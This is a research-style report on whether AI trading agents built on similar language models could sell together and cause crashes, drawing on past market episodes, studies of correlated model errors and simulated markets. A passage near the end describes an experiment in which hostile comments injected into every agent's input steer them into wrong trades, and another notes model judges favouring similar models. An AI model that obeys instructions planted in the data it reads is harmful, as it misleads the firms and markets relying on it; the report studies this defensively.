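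Khandani and Lo explain the losses with what they call the unwind hypothesis. Suppose two funds both own share A and have sold share B short. One of them needs cash, perhaps because a lender has demanded more collateral. It sells A, which lowers A's price, and buys back B, which raises B's price. The other fund now loses on both positions, although nothing has happened to either company. If it reduces its positions to limit its risk, it pushes A's price lower still and B's price higher. The overall market can stay calm because one group of shares rises while the other falls.

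In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to estimate when the selling happened. Their simulations suggested a small unwind on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a larger one on 6 August, from the start of trading until 1 p.m. Market makers seem to have begun withdrawing some of their capital on 8 August. Khandani and Lo also found that a simulated market-making strategy lost a significant amount that week, which would give real market makers a reason to leave. So thin liquidity probably made these losses worse too.

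A strategy published in 1990 and many secretive funds lost money at the same time, which would be a strange coincidence if they didn't hold similar portfolios. The rebound on Friday also suggests that forced trading, rather than news about the companies, had moved the prices. A fund that had closed its positions on Thursday would have missed the rebound.

But Khandani and Lo did not identify the first seller, and they inferred the unwinding from simulated returns. They described their account of the timing as "conjectures". They also found signs that funds reduced similar positions from July until the end of the year. So, as in Manski's reflection problem, some of the funds may have been responding separately to that summer's credit troubles rather than to one another's sales.

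The funds could end up with similar portfolios without sharing any code, because teams that study the same historical prices and look for the same kinds of bargain will probably buy many of the same shares.

### A false headline and a common margin rule

In other episodes, traders with little in common acted together because they received the same message or traded under the same rules.

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell by more than 140 points, about 1%, and recovered within minutes once the report was known to be false. This was a shared input failure, much like the old United Airlines story in 2008. Both people and news-reading programs could have acted on the message. Traders with different strategies might all have sold, because a real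 attack would have been a good reason to sell. A 1% fall seems modest for such news, so the episode is weak evidence that the traders' reactions amplified one another.

Feedback was much stronger in cryptocurrencies on 10 October 2025. That Friday, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices began to fall. Many traders had borrowed to enlarge their bets. Crypto exchanges protect themselves by automatically closing these positions when a trader's collateral runs low. If a trader puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin, and the exchange closes the position once only $100 of collateral remains, a 9% fall in bitcoin will trigger the closure. The exchange then sells the bitcoin, which lowers the price and brings other traders closer to their limits.

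Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions this way within a day, the most on record, according to the data company CoinGlass. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value. The worst of the selling was over in about an hour. Bitcoin was back at around $115,000 three days later, but it did not regain its earlier price that year.

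Shared data made matters worse on Binance, the largest exchange, which valued some collateral at prices from its own order books. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had pledged it as collateral could lose their positions even if their other bets were sound. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

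The traders in this cascade included beginners and professional firms, and they owned the coins for many reasons. Their strategies made little difference once the exchanges took control of their positions.

### How alike are trading algorithms on ordinary days?

Crashes attract attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often similar algorithms trade together without trouble. Economists have used longer records to study this.

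Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2012), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied trades between the euro, dollar and yen from 2003 to 2007. Their data came from EBS, the main electronic platform for dealers trading these currencies, and showed whether a person or a computer was on each side of a trade. By the end of 2007, computers took part in about 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and 80% of euro-yen trading.

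The economists couldn't see the algorithms, so they inferred their similarity from who traded with whom. Two programs that both want to buy dollars can't trade with each other. If computers often want the same thing at the same time, they will trade with one another less, and with people more, than chance would predict. An invented example shows how the measure works when computers post 40% of the offers and accept 40% of them:

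| Who posted the offer, who accepted it | Share of trading if matching is random | Share if computers often want the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Person, person (HH) | 36% | 28% |
| Computer, person (CH) | 24% | 32% |
| Person, computer (HC) | 24% | 32% |
| Computer, computer (CC) | 16% | 8% |
| R = (HC/CC) / (HH/CH) | 1.0 | 4.6 |

If matching is random, R equals 1, even when computers accept offers more often than they post them. A higher R is a sign that computers' strategies are more alike than people's. For all three currency pairs, R was above 1 on more than 95% of the days for which the economists could calculate it. It was highest for euro-yen, where computers often looked for moments when the rate was out of line with the other two. Every program that spotted such a gap would make the same trade.

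Despite this, Chaboud and colleagues found no evidence that algorithmic trading caused excess volatility. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered 2006 and 2007, they found that volatility was, if anything, slightly lower when there was more algorithmic trading. Because volatility could also affect how much computers trade, they tried to isolate the computers' influence by using the algorithmic trading capacity that traders had installed.

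R compares computers with people as groups, so it can't show which firms resembled one another. In *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms*, Boehmer, Li and Saar (2017) followed 31 individual HFT firms in Canada. They chose 30 days between June 2010 and March 2011: the ten on which the stock index rose most, the ten on which it fell most and the ten on which it moved least. They counted each firm's new orders, cancellations and immediate trades in each of 52 shares, second by second. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying patterns shared by many series.

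They found three such patterns, which seemed to correspond to market making, arbitrage between exchanges and short-term bets on price direction. Fourteen firms followed at least one of them and sent 96% of the HFT firms' messages. The other 17 firms had no clear common strategy but did about a fifth of all the HFT firms' trading.

These results show that a few strategies dominated, but the firms were far from copies of one another. The strongest pattern accounted for 11.66% of the variation in the 31 firms' activity. Each firm contributes 1 unit of variance in this method, so the pattern's variance is 0.1166 × 31, or about 3.6. That variance must be at least 1 + 30r, where r is the average correlation between two firms' activity, so r was at most about 0.09. One-second intervals may hide some similarity, since one firm can react just after another. Firms that followed the same pattern must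 also have been more correlated with each other than this average.

This correlation also measures when firms are active, whether they buy or sell. Boehmer and colleagues found much less similarity in buying minus selling. Two market makers may both rush to update their prices after the same news, even if one then buys and the other sells. Similarity in direction matters more for the argument about crashes.

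When the firms that made markets used more similar strategies, most shares had lower short-term volatility. In a 2015 draft, Boehmer and colleagues also looked for a common influence on share returns from similar HFT strategies and found no evidence of one. However, they warned that their results reflect normal conditions and may not hold in a breakdown like that of May 2010. On the ten worst days in their sample, the average share fell only 1.72%.

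### Do the algorithms push prices too far?

It is easier to see firms trading in the same direction in Benos, Brugler and colleagues (2016), *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*. They compared how ten high-frequency trading firms and the ten largest investment banks traded 92 leading British shares over the last four months of 2012. They used about 25 million trades to test whether one firm's trading predicted what other firms would do over the next ten trades in the same share.

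When one HFT firm bought aggressively, by accepting other traders' offers, other HFT firms tended to do the same. The estimate implies that if each of the ten firms bought 100 shares in one trade, their influence on one another would raise the group's purchases in the next trade by about 50 shares in total. The banks hardly followed one another in this way. HFT firms also tended to build up holdings at the same time, whereas the banks tended to take on one another's holdings.

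Prices usually stayed at their new level after HFT firms traded in the same direction, but tended to reverse after banks did. Prices reverse in a flash crash by definition, so the HFT firms were not producing small flash crashes every day. Benos and colleagues concluded that these firms were probably trading alike because they had the same information and interpreted it correctly.

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied only short periods of very large price moves on the Nasdaq exchange. According to Boehmer and colleagues' summary, HFT firms as a group supplied more liquidity than they used in these periods, so they may have dampened the moves. In the version published in 2018, this was true only of moves in single shares. When several shares made extreme moves at once, HFT firms used more liquidity than they supplied.

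That exception matters because an HFT firm can easily absorb losses on one share while its other positions are doing well. If many shares fall together, the firm may reach its overall risk limit, and so may its competitors. Bellia and colleagues found a similar pattern in other crashes.

### Why can algorithms trade alike without raising volatility?

Agents that trade alike can steady a price if their feedback gain is negative, as in currency arbitrage. Suppose one euro is worth $1.20 and one dollar is worth 100 yen. A euro should then cost 120 yen. If it costs 121 yen, every arbitrage program will sell euros for yen. Their trades are almost perfectly correlated, but they push the price back down and stop when it reaches 120 yen.

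Chaboud and colleagues found evidence of this process. Opportunities for such trades fell by more than 90% between 2003–04 and 2007, and there were fewer of them when algorithms' strategies were more correlated. They also tested whether highly correlated trading made price moves more likely to continue or reverse predictably, a sign of inefficient prices. They found a small effect in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

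Similar market makers can steady prices by competing. If five firms use similar methods to estimate what a share is worth, each must offer a price close to its estimate to win any business. Spreads then narrow, so the recorded price jumps less. Boehmer and colleagues give this as one explanation for the lower volatility in their data.

Both benefits rely on conditions that a crisis can remove. Arbitrageurs must be able to trade in all the markets involved, which was difficult when New York's electronic order system slowed in 1987. Market makers must be willing to hold inventory. Five similar firms that compete closely in calm markets could all withdraw if they have similar risk limits.

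Some evidence suggests that market makers do not become more alike under stress. Benos and colleagues cite a study by Anand and Venkataraman, which found that Toronto market makers' supply of liquidity was more closely correlated when volatility was low. This makes a joint withdrawal less likely in moderately turbulent markets, but it doesn't establish what would happen in a crash.

### What averages can miss

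A rare but harmful failure may barely change an average. Imagine two markets over 1,000 days. With varied traders, a typical daily move is 1% on 999 days and 3% on the worst day. The average variance, in squared percentage points, is (999 × 1 + 9)/1,000, or 1.008. With similar traders, the variance is 0.95 on the 999 ordinary days, but a typical move on the worst day is 5%, so the average variance is (999 × 0.95 + 25)/1,000, or 0.974. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that similar traders make the market calmer, even though its worst day is much worse.

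Many studies also cover too short a period to include such a day. The British data span 80 trading days, which gives them only about an 8% chance of including a one-in-1,000 day. Chaboud and colleagues had more than four years of data, and so a much better chance. In the abstract of the published version (2014), they wrote that the correlation among algorithms did not appear to harm the market, "at least not on average".

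The algorithms' similarity looks much less harmless on one day in their data, 16 August 2007, a week after the hedge funds' losses. The dollar fell sharply against the yen at around 6 a.m. and again at around noon in New York, on the most volatile day in the sample for that currency pair. Both times, computers as a group were selling dollars aggressively, mainly to people. People initiated more trades than computers did, but their purchases and sales nearly balanced. After noon, people began to buy dollars, and the dollar recovered part of its loss.

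Observers at the time blamed the carry trade, in which investors borrow yen at low interest rates to invest in currencies that pay more. If they need to get out quickly, they all have to buy yen to repay their loans. Many algorithms may have been closing this trade at the same time, which would make the episode another case of shared positions. Chaboud and colleagues cautioned against drawing general conclusions from one day, and noted that the yen had also risen by more than 7% in one day in October 1998, as investors abandoned the same trade, years before EBS allowed any algorithms to trade there.

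## How widely do AI agents share models, and how alike does that make them?

As of late 2026, few financial firms let AI agents trade without a person's approval. Agents are common in other work, though, and many run on models from the same few companies.

### Who lets agents trade?

The best figures come from the UK. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey of how firms use AI. They heard from 196 firms, and 105 of these answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105:

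| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents of any kind | 80% |
| Use agents to support people's decisions | 80% |
| Have agents that carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Have agents that need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Have agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |
| Use agents to execute trades, or plan to within a year | At most 9% |

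Two per cent of 105 firms is about two, and 9% is about nine. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself either.

These counts could understate the agents' influence on prices, because a few firms may do most of the trading, as they did among automated traders in the 2014 Treasury rally. Agents that only advise people can also affect prices. If analysts at fifty funds ask one model about the same news and follow its advice, they may all place orders in the same direction. But people usually take minutes to act, which gives buyers time to arrive.

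The Bank and the FCA point out that the results describe only the firms that took part. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that, in a global survey by the University of Cambridge, over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but about 21% had moved beyond pilot projects. It thinks the 21% are mostly financial technology companies whose agents do narrow, repeatable tasks.

Reliable counts of retail customers who let agents trade for them are hard to find. A survey of firms would miss someone who connects an agent to their own brokerage account. *The Mills Review* (2026), Sheldon Mills's report for the FCA, lists new consumer journeys as one of four shifts AI is bringing to retail finance, so the number of these customers may grow.

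No official investigation appears to have traced a market break to language-model agents. Some software vendors' blogs describe an "Agent Flash Crash" in March 2026 and blame a cryptocurrency crash in February 2026 on 15,000 agents, but no regulator or major news organisation seems to have confirmed either story. The precise figure is a reason for doubt, because to count the agents behind a crash, an investigator would have to identify each account from records and then find out what software it was running. Neither story should count as evidence until someone has done that work.

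### How concentrated are the suppliers?

The market for models is much more concentrated than the market for financial services. In its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Cambridge Judge Business School found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used DeepSeek's. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of the four suppliers. If firms chose their suppliers independently, two firms picked at random would both use OpenAI 58% of the time.

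Firms that share a supplier don't necessarily trade on the same model. One bank might use OpenAI to draft emails and another to summarise contracts, while both trade with programs they wrote themselves. Firms may also use different versions of the same supplier's models. The Cambridge figures therefore show only how many firms could end up trading on the same model.

In the UK's 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers made up 44% of reported model suppliers and 73% of cloud suppliers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). By 2026, the top three's share of cloud and computing relationships had reached 79%. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

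Concentration in cloud computing creates a different danger than sharing a model does. If a cloud company fails, the agents that depend on it stop, whichever models they use. If those agents were market makers, that could remove many of the orders from an order book, but it wouldn't make the agents all sell.

Regulators have limited ways to tell how many traders share a model. The UK survey runs only every two years and relies on firms' own reports, and the firms may not know much either. 凤凰网 reported that only 24% said they understood their outside suppliers' systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. The Bank of England, responding to a parliamentary inquiry, described a consortium with industry that is studying dependence on model suppliers and the spread of AI into trading.

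Trading records identify accounts but not the models behind them, so an investigator would have to ask each firm which model and version it had used, and with what instructions and data.

European regulators have received similar warnings. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, examines how AI might create or amplify threats to the whole financial system. It recommends an approach that the Board's press release, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (European Systemic Risk Board, 2025), calls "thoughtful and measured". This could include changes to the rules that keep financial institutions sound.

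### How can a better model lead to worse decisions?

Firms may share a model because it is the best one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a model can leave all of them worse off, even when nothing unusual happens.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's. Or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

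Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A firm's recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When either doesn't rank the outstanding candidate first, that candidate is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. The outstanding candidate is among them 80% + 10% = 90% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the outstanding candidate 70% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiters, who judge independently, pick the outstanding candidate from the remaining two 77.5% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.775, or about 93%.

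The next table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.8% | 45.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival chooses, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 45.0% chance instead of 46.6%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking. This is why an independent ranking helps the firm that chooses second. The other condition is that this firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

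The theorem guarantees only that a more accurate algorithm with this effect exists. In the example, if the algorithm put the outstanding candidate first more than 86.5% of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two firms with separate recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

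Neither model includes a market price. In the hiring example, firms lose a useful second opinion, but one bad hire doesn't cause the next firm to make a worse one. The theorem supports the argument that firms acting sensibly can end up too similar, as Wagner's banks did, but it doesn't show that they would cause a crash.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Choosing a different model from one's rivals helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) with two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

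| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, compared with four on Helm.

Models from the same company agreed more, but on Helm, accuracy mattered much more than company. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, this rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

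Different suppliers don't guarantee different models, either. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A regulator who counted suppliers would have treated these as two independent models.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If the errors of a large group of agents were this closely correlated, averaging their judgements would be worth no more than about 1.5 independent agents, since 1/0.65 is about 1.5. The true correlation may be lower, because if a human rater misjudged a CV, all the models that rated it correctly would appear to share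 an error.

### What is chance-adjusted agreement?

Simple agreement rates are hard to compare, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors were independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtracted the agreement that independent models would show:

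Adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options, the expected agreement is a₁·a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(m−1). The first part is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. An adjusted agreement of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. Some invented pairs, answering questions with four options, show how much difference the adjustment makes:

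| Accuracy of each model | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 33% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 70% | 65% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.46 |

The first two pairs agree equally often, but the less accurate models are much more alike in their mistakes. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probability that a model gives to each option, so two models that give nearly equal probability to the same two answers don't count as completely different when they pick different ones.

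They used it to compare 130 models. They sorted these into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as most commercial models are.

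Better models can fail together less often even when their mistakes are more alike. Suppose two older models each get 40% of questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to 10% of them. Two newer models each get 10% wrong and give the same wrong answer to 5%. Shared mistakes are half as common in the newer pair, but when one newer model errs, the other repeats the mistake 50% of the time, compared with 25% for the older pair. Firms that upgrade may have fewer failures, but using different models may protect them less when a failure occurs.

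The chance adjustment also assumes that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If one wrong option looks right, models with nothing in common may choose it, as people would. The question then makes them agree more often than chance predicts, and switching models wouldn't remove that agreement.

Models that all fail don't always fail in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions. The answer key may be wrong in some of the unanimous cases.

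A more recent test suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

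Shared mistakes also make it risky to have one model check another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A bank that asks a second model to approve its trading agent's orders may therefore get less protection than it expects.

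### Are models becoming alike on the inside?

Some researchers think that models make similar mistakes because they represent the world in similar ways. A model turns each input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers called a representation. Two models have similar representations if they place the same items close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that representations are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, even between models that process text and models that process images.

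In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found the evidence for convergence between text and image models much weaker than it had seemed. Huh and colleagues had taken 1,024 pictures with captions and measured how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours matched its caption's ten nearest neighbours. In Koepke and colleagues' version of this test, about 13.5% matched, but the share dropped to 0.8% when they expanded the set to 15 million pictures and captions. In a small set, both models might place one car near another only because nothing is closer. With millions of items, the image model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

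Another problem is that some of the measured convergence may be spurious, because larger models offer more room for chance correlations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains this critique, which comes from Gröger and colleagues.

This dispute is mostly about text and images, so it gives little reason to expect differences among trading agents that all run on language models. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models and found that the models ordered similar items in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But they also cite work showing that models can behave alike even when their representations differ. Measuring agents' behavior is therefore more useful than comparing their representations for predicting whether they will sell together.

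### What do instructions, data and tools change?

Two firms using the same model can make their agents behave differently by changing the agents' other components. How much each change helps depends on which part of the decision it affects.

Rewording the prompt seems to be the least reliable way to make agents that share a model behave differently. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model wrote was less varied than the code it had learned from. Changing the prompts, or the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, didn't solve the problem. The code was even less varied when developers had trained the model further on human preferences. This result is relevant to markets even if language models prove too slow to trade in milliseconds, because firms can use them to write the fast programs that do.

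Giving agents different goals should make their behaviour vary more than rewording their prompts would, because a pension fund's agent and a short seller's can reach the same judgement and still place opposite orders.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, can also create differences, but much of the shared base may remain. For example, when Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and a related text-only model both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A fund that fine-tunes a model on its own trading history may change how the agent sizes its orders without changing how it interprets a central bank's announcement.

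Tools and data can remove errors that agents share, or introduce new ones. Agents that look up a company's debts in a reliable source no longer repeat their model's mistaken memory of them. But if every agent uses the same source and it is wrong, they share a new error. Private data makes agents differ only if it affects their decisions. Agents that remember different trades may also draw different lessons.

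A shock can make agents' estimates more correlated despite these differences. Suppose each agent's estimate of a share's value varies for private reasons with a variance of 0.9, and for reasons common to all agents with a variance of 0.1. The correlation between two agents' estimates is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1. On a day of alarming news, the common variance might grow to 0.9. If the private variance stays the same, the correlation rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.5.

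### Why the same answer does not mean the same trade

Tests of how alike models are mostly use multiple-choice questions, a limitation Goel and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Unlike a trading order, an answer to such a question has no size or timing and doesn't affect what comes next. Any of these features can determine whether agreement among agents is harmless or causes a crash.

Timing matters because buyers need time to arrive. Suppose 100 agents each decide to sell 1,000 shares, and new buyers arrive wanting a total of 20,000 shares a minute. If the agents spread their sales over an hour, they sell about 1,700 shares a minute, and there are easily enough buyers. If they all sell in the same minute, 80,000 shares have no new buyer. A test that compared only the agents' decisions would show perfect agreement in both cases.

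The tests can also understate the danger, because they don't count agreement on correct answers. In a market, traders who agree move the price even when they are right, as the British high-frequency traders seem to have done. If all the agents rightly conclude that a bank is in trouble, they may sell its shares at once.

A more useful test would give agents their real instructions, tools and holdings, let them trade as the price falls, and record what each one buys or sells each minute. Researchers could then estimate the feedback gain as well as the correlation. They could also replace some agents with ones built on other models and see whether the price falls less. Ross and colleagues have done part of this by measuring the correlation among different models' trading decisions.

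## What happens when language models trade in simulated markets?

In a simulated market, researchers can change the traders while keeping everything else the same and compare what happens to the price, whereas nobody can rerun the 2010 crash with a more varied set of traders. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) describes a simulated stock market and argues that it allows this kind of experiment. Other researchers have used simulations to study how similar language models' orders are and what makes many agents sell at once.

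### Which kind of agreement is dangerous?

Agents that agree can steady a price, as currency arbitrageurs do. To separate this helpful agreement from the harmful kind, Ross and colleagues split each order into two parts:

Order = λ × (value − price) + remainder

Here λ is the number of shares an agent buys, on average, for each dollar by which the share is underpriced. The economists call λ × (value − price) the corrective part of an agent's order and the rest of its order the non-corrective part. Suppose an agent's λ is 0.5 and a share worth $120 trades at $100. If the agent orders 13 shares, 10 are corrective and three are non-corrective.

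The remainder could reflect a recent price trend, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. If agents' remainders are correlated, the variance formula for shared errors applies, and adding agents can't reduce the variance below a certain level.

### Do better models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading situations that varied in the gap between price and value, the price trend, volatility and analyst views. They presented each situation to each model five times and averaged the five answers. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

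Pairs of more capable models had more closely correlated remainders, whether the economists measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The variance of a typical model's remainder was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. At that correlation, averaging over even a very large number of agents reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

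The link with capability is less certain than 21 pairs would suggest, because each model appears in six of them. If six models had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, and a weak, erratic seventh had a correlation of 0.1 with each of them, a regression on the 21 pairs would show a strong link with capability, although all the evidence came from one model. That could have happened here. Llama 3.2 3B has the lowest score on both measures among the models the economists list, and most of the others score more than twice as high on MMLU-Pro.

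Averaging five answers from each model also makes the models look more alike than their single orders would. If half the variance in one answer comes from something two models share and half is random, their single answers have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five answers divides the random variance by five, which raises the correlation to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. More capable models may answer more consistently, which would raise their correlation even if their judgements were no more alike.

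The finding about providers is even weaker. The economists list eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven in the test came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, too few to reveal a modest effect. Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison also found that sharing a company added little, which makes the result more believable. But neither comparison paired a model with a copy of itself, as would happen in a market full of agents running on the same model.

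### What happens when the agents know the value?

Ross and colleagues next put agents into simulated markets for a single stock. Each market contained agents that all ran on one model, and "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. A share was worth $100 for the first third of the 100 rounds, then $120, then $90. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the share's value.

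Tracking error, the average distance between price and value, fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders, for all three models the economists tried. The table shows the results with no noise traders left.

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of underpricing (λ) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

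The most capable model, Sonnet, left the largest error because it traded the most cautiously. With just three models, this pattern is only suggestive.

Noise traders were an easy benchmark for the language models because they move the price towards value only by chance. Any trader that reads the estimate of value and buys below it will do better, but a real market doesn't display such an estimate to everyone. The economists also never mixed models in one market, so they compared a monoculture with random traders. Testing the argument from flash crashes requires comparing a monoculture with a varied group of competent traders.

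Ross and colleagues also did not vary the number of traders, and their pricing rule would have hidden part of the effect of doing so. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average order, so a thousand identical agents moved it no further than ten would have. In a real market, orders add up, and a large crowd of identical buyers can push the price too far. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that varying the population is an important test still to be done.

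### What if every agent reads the same false commentary?

In their third test, Ross and colleagues added eight market comments to the information every agent received in every round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the hostile version, all eight claimed the displayed estimate overstated the share's value by 25–30% and told agents to trade on a lower figure.

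With neutral comments, every order the agents placed moved the price towards the share's value. With hostile comments, 68% of orders did so for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Tracking error grew with the proportion of language models in the market and reached five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone.

When the share's value rose to $120 while its price was still near $100, an agent that relied on the comments would have valued it at $92 to $96 and sold when it should have bought. Every other agent had read the same comments, so adding more agents increased the error.

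This failure can happen without the feedback seen in a flash crash. An agent that believed the comments would have no reason to keep selling once the price reached the false value. In that respect, the test is more like the United Airlines episode of 2008 than the crash of 2010.

The hostile comments also told the agents what to do, so the result partly measures how readily the agents follow instructions. A trading firm could tell its agent to treat news as evidence and never as instructions, which might make the agent harder to manipulate. The agents had no contrary reports and no way to check the claim. All three models went wrong, so switching models would probably have helped less than adding an independent source of news.

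This test had three runs per condition, and the previous one had five. Those are enough runs to show a large average effect but too few to find rare disasters. If one run in 20 ended in a crash, there would be a 77% chance of seeing no crash in five runs and an 86% chance of seeing none in three.

### Do language models follow the herd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee compared language models with people by repeating a herding experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals and published in 2009. Herding, in this experiment, means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders.

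An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one after another. Each sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, each trader states what it would do in either case. A market maker adjusts the price after every trade.

In a version with uncertain news, there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the asset. If nothing has, the asset is worth 50 and nobody has useful information. Traders who receive a signal know that something has happened, but the market maker doesn't, so it adjusts the price too slowly.

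Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The table uses figures from Hansen and Lee (2026), a revised version of the study.

| Decision | People, certain news | Models, certain news | People, uncertain news | Models, uncertain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
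| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models never herded. In the 9.4% of cases where they ignored their signals, they traded against the majority.

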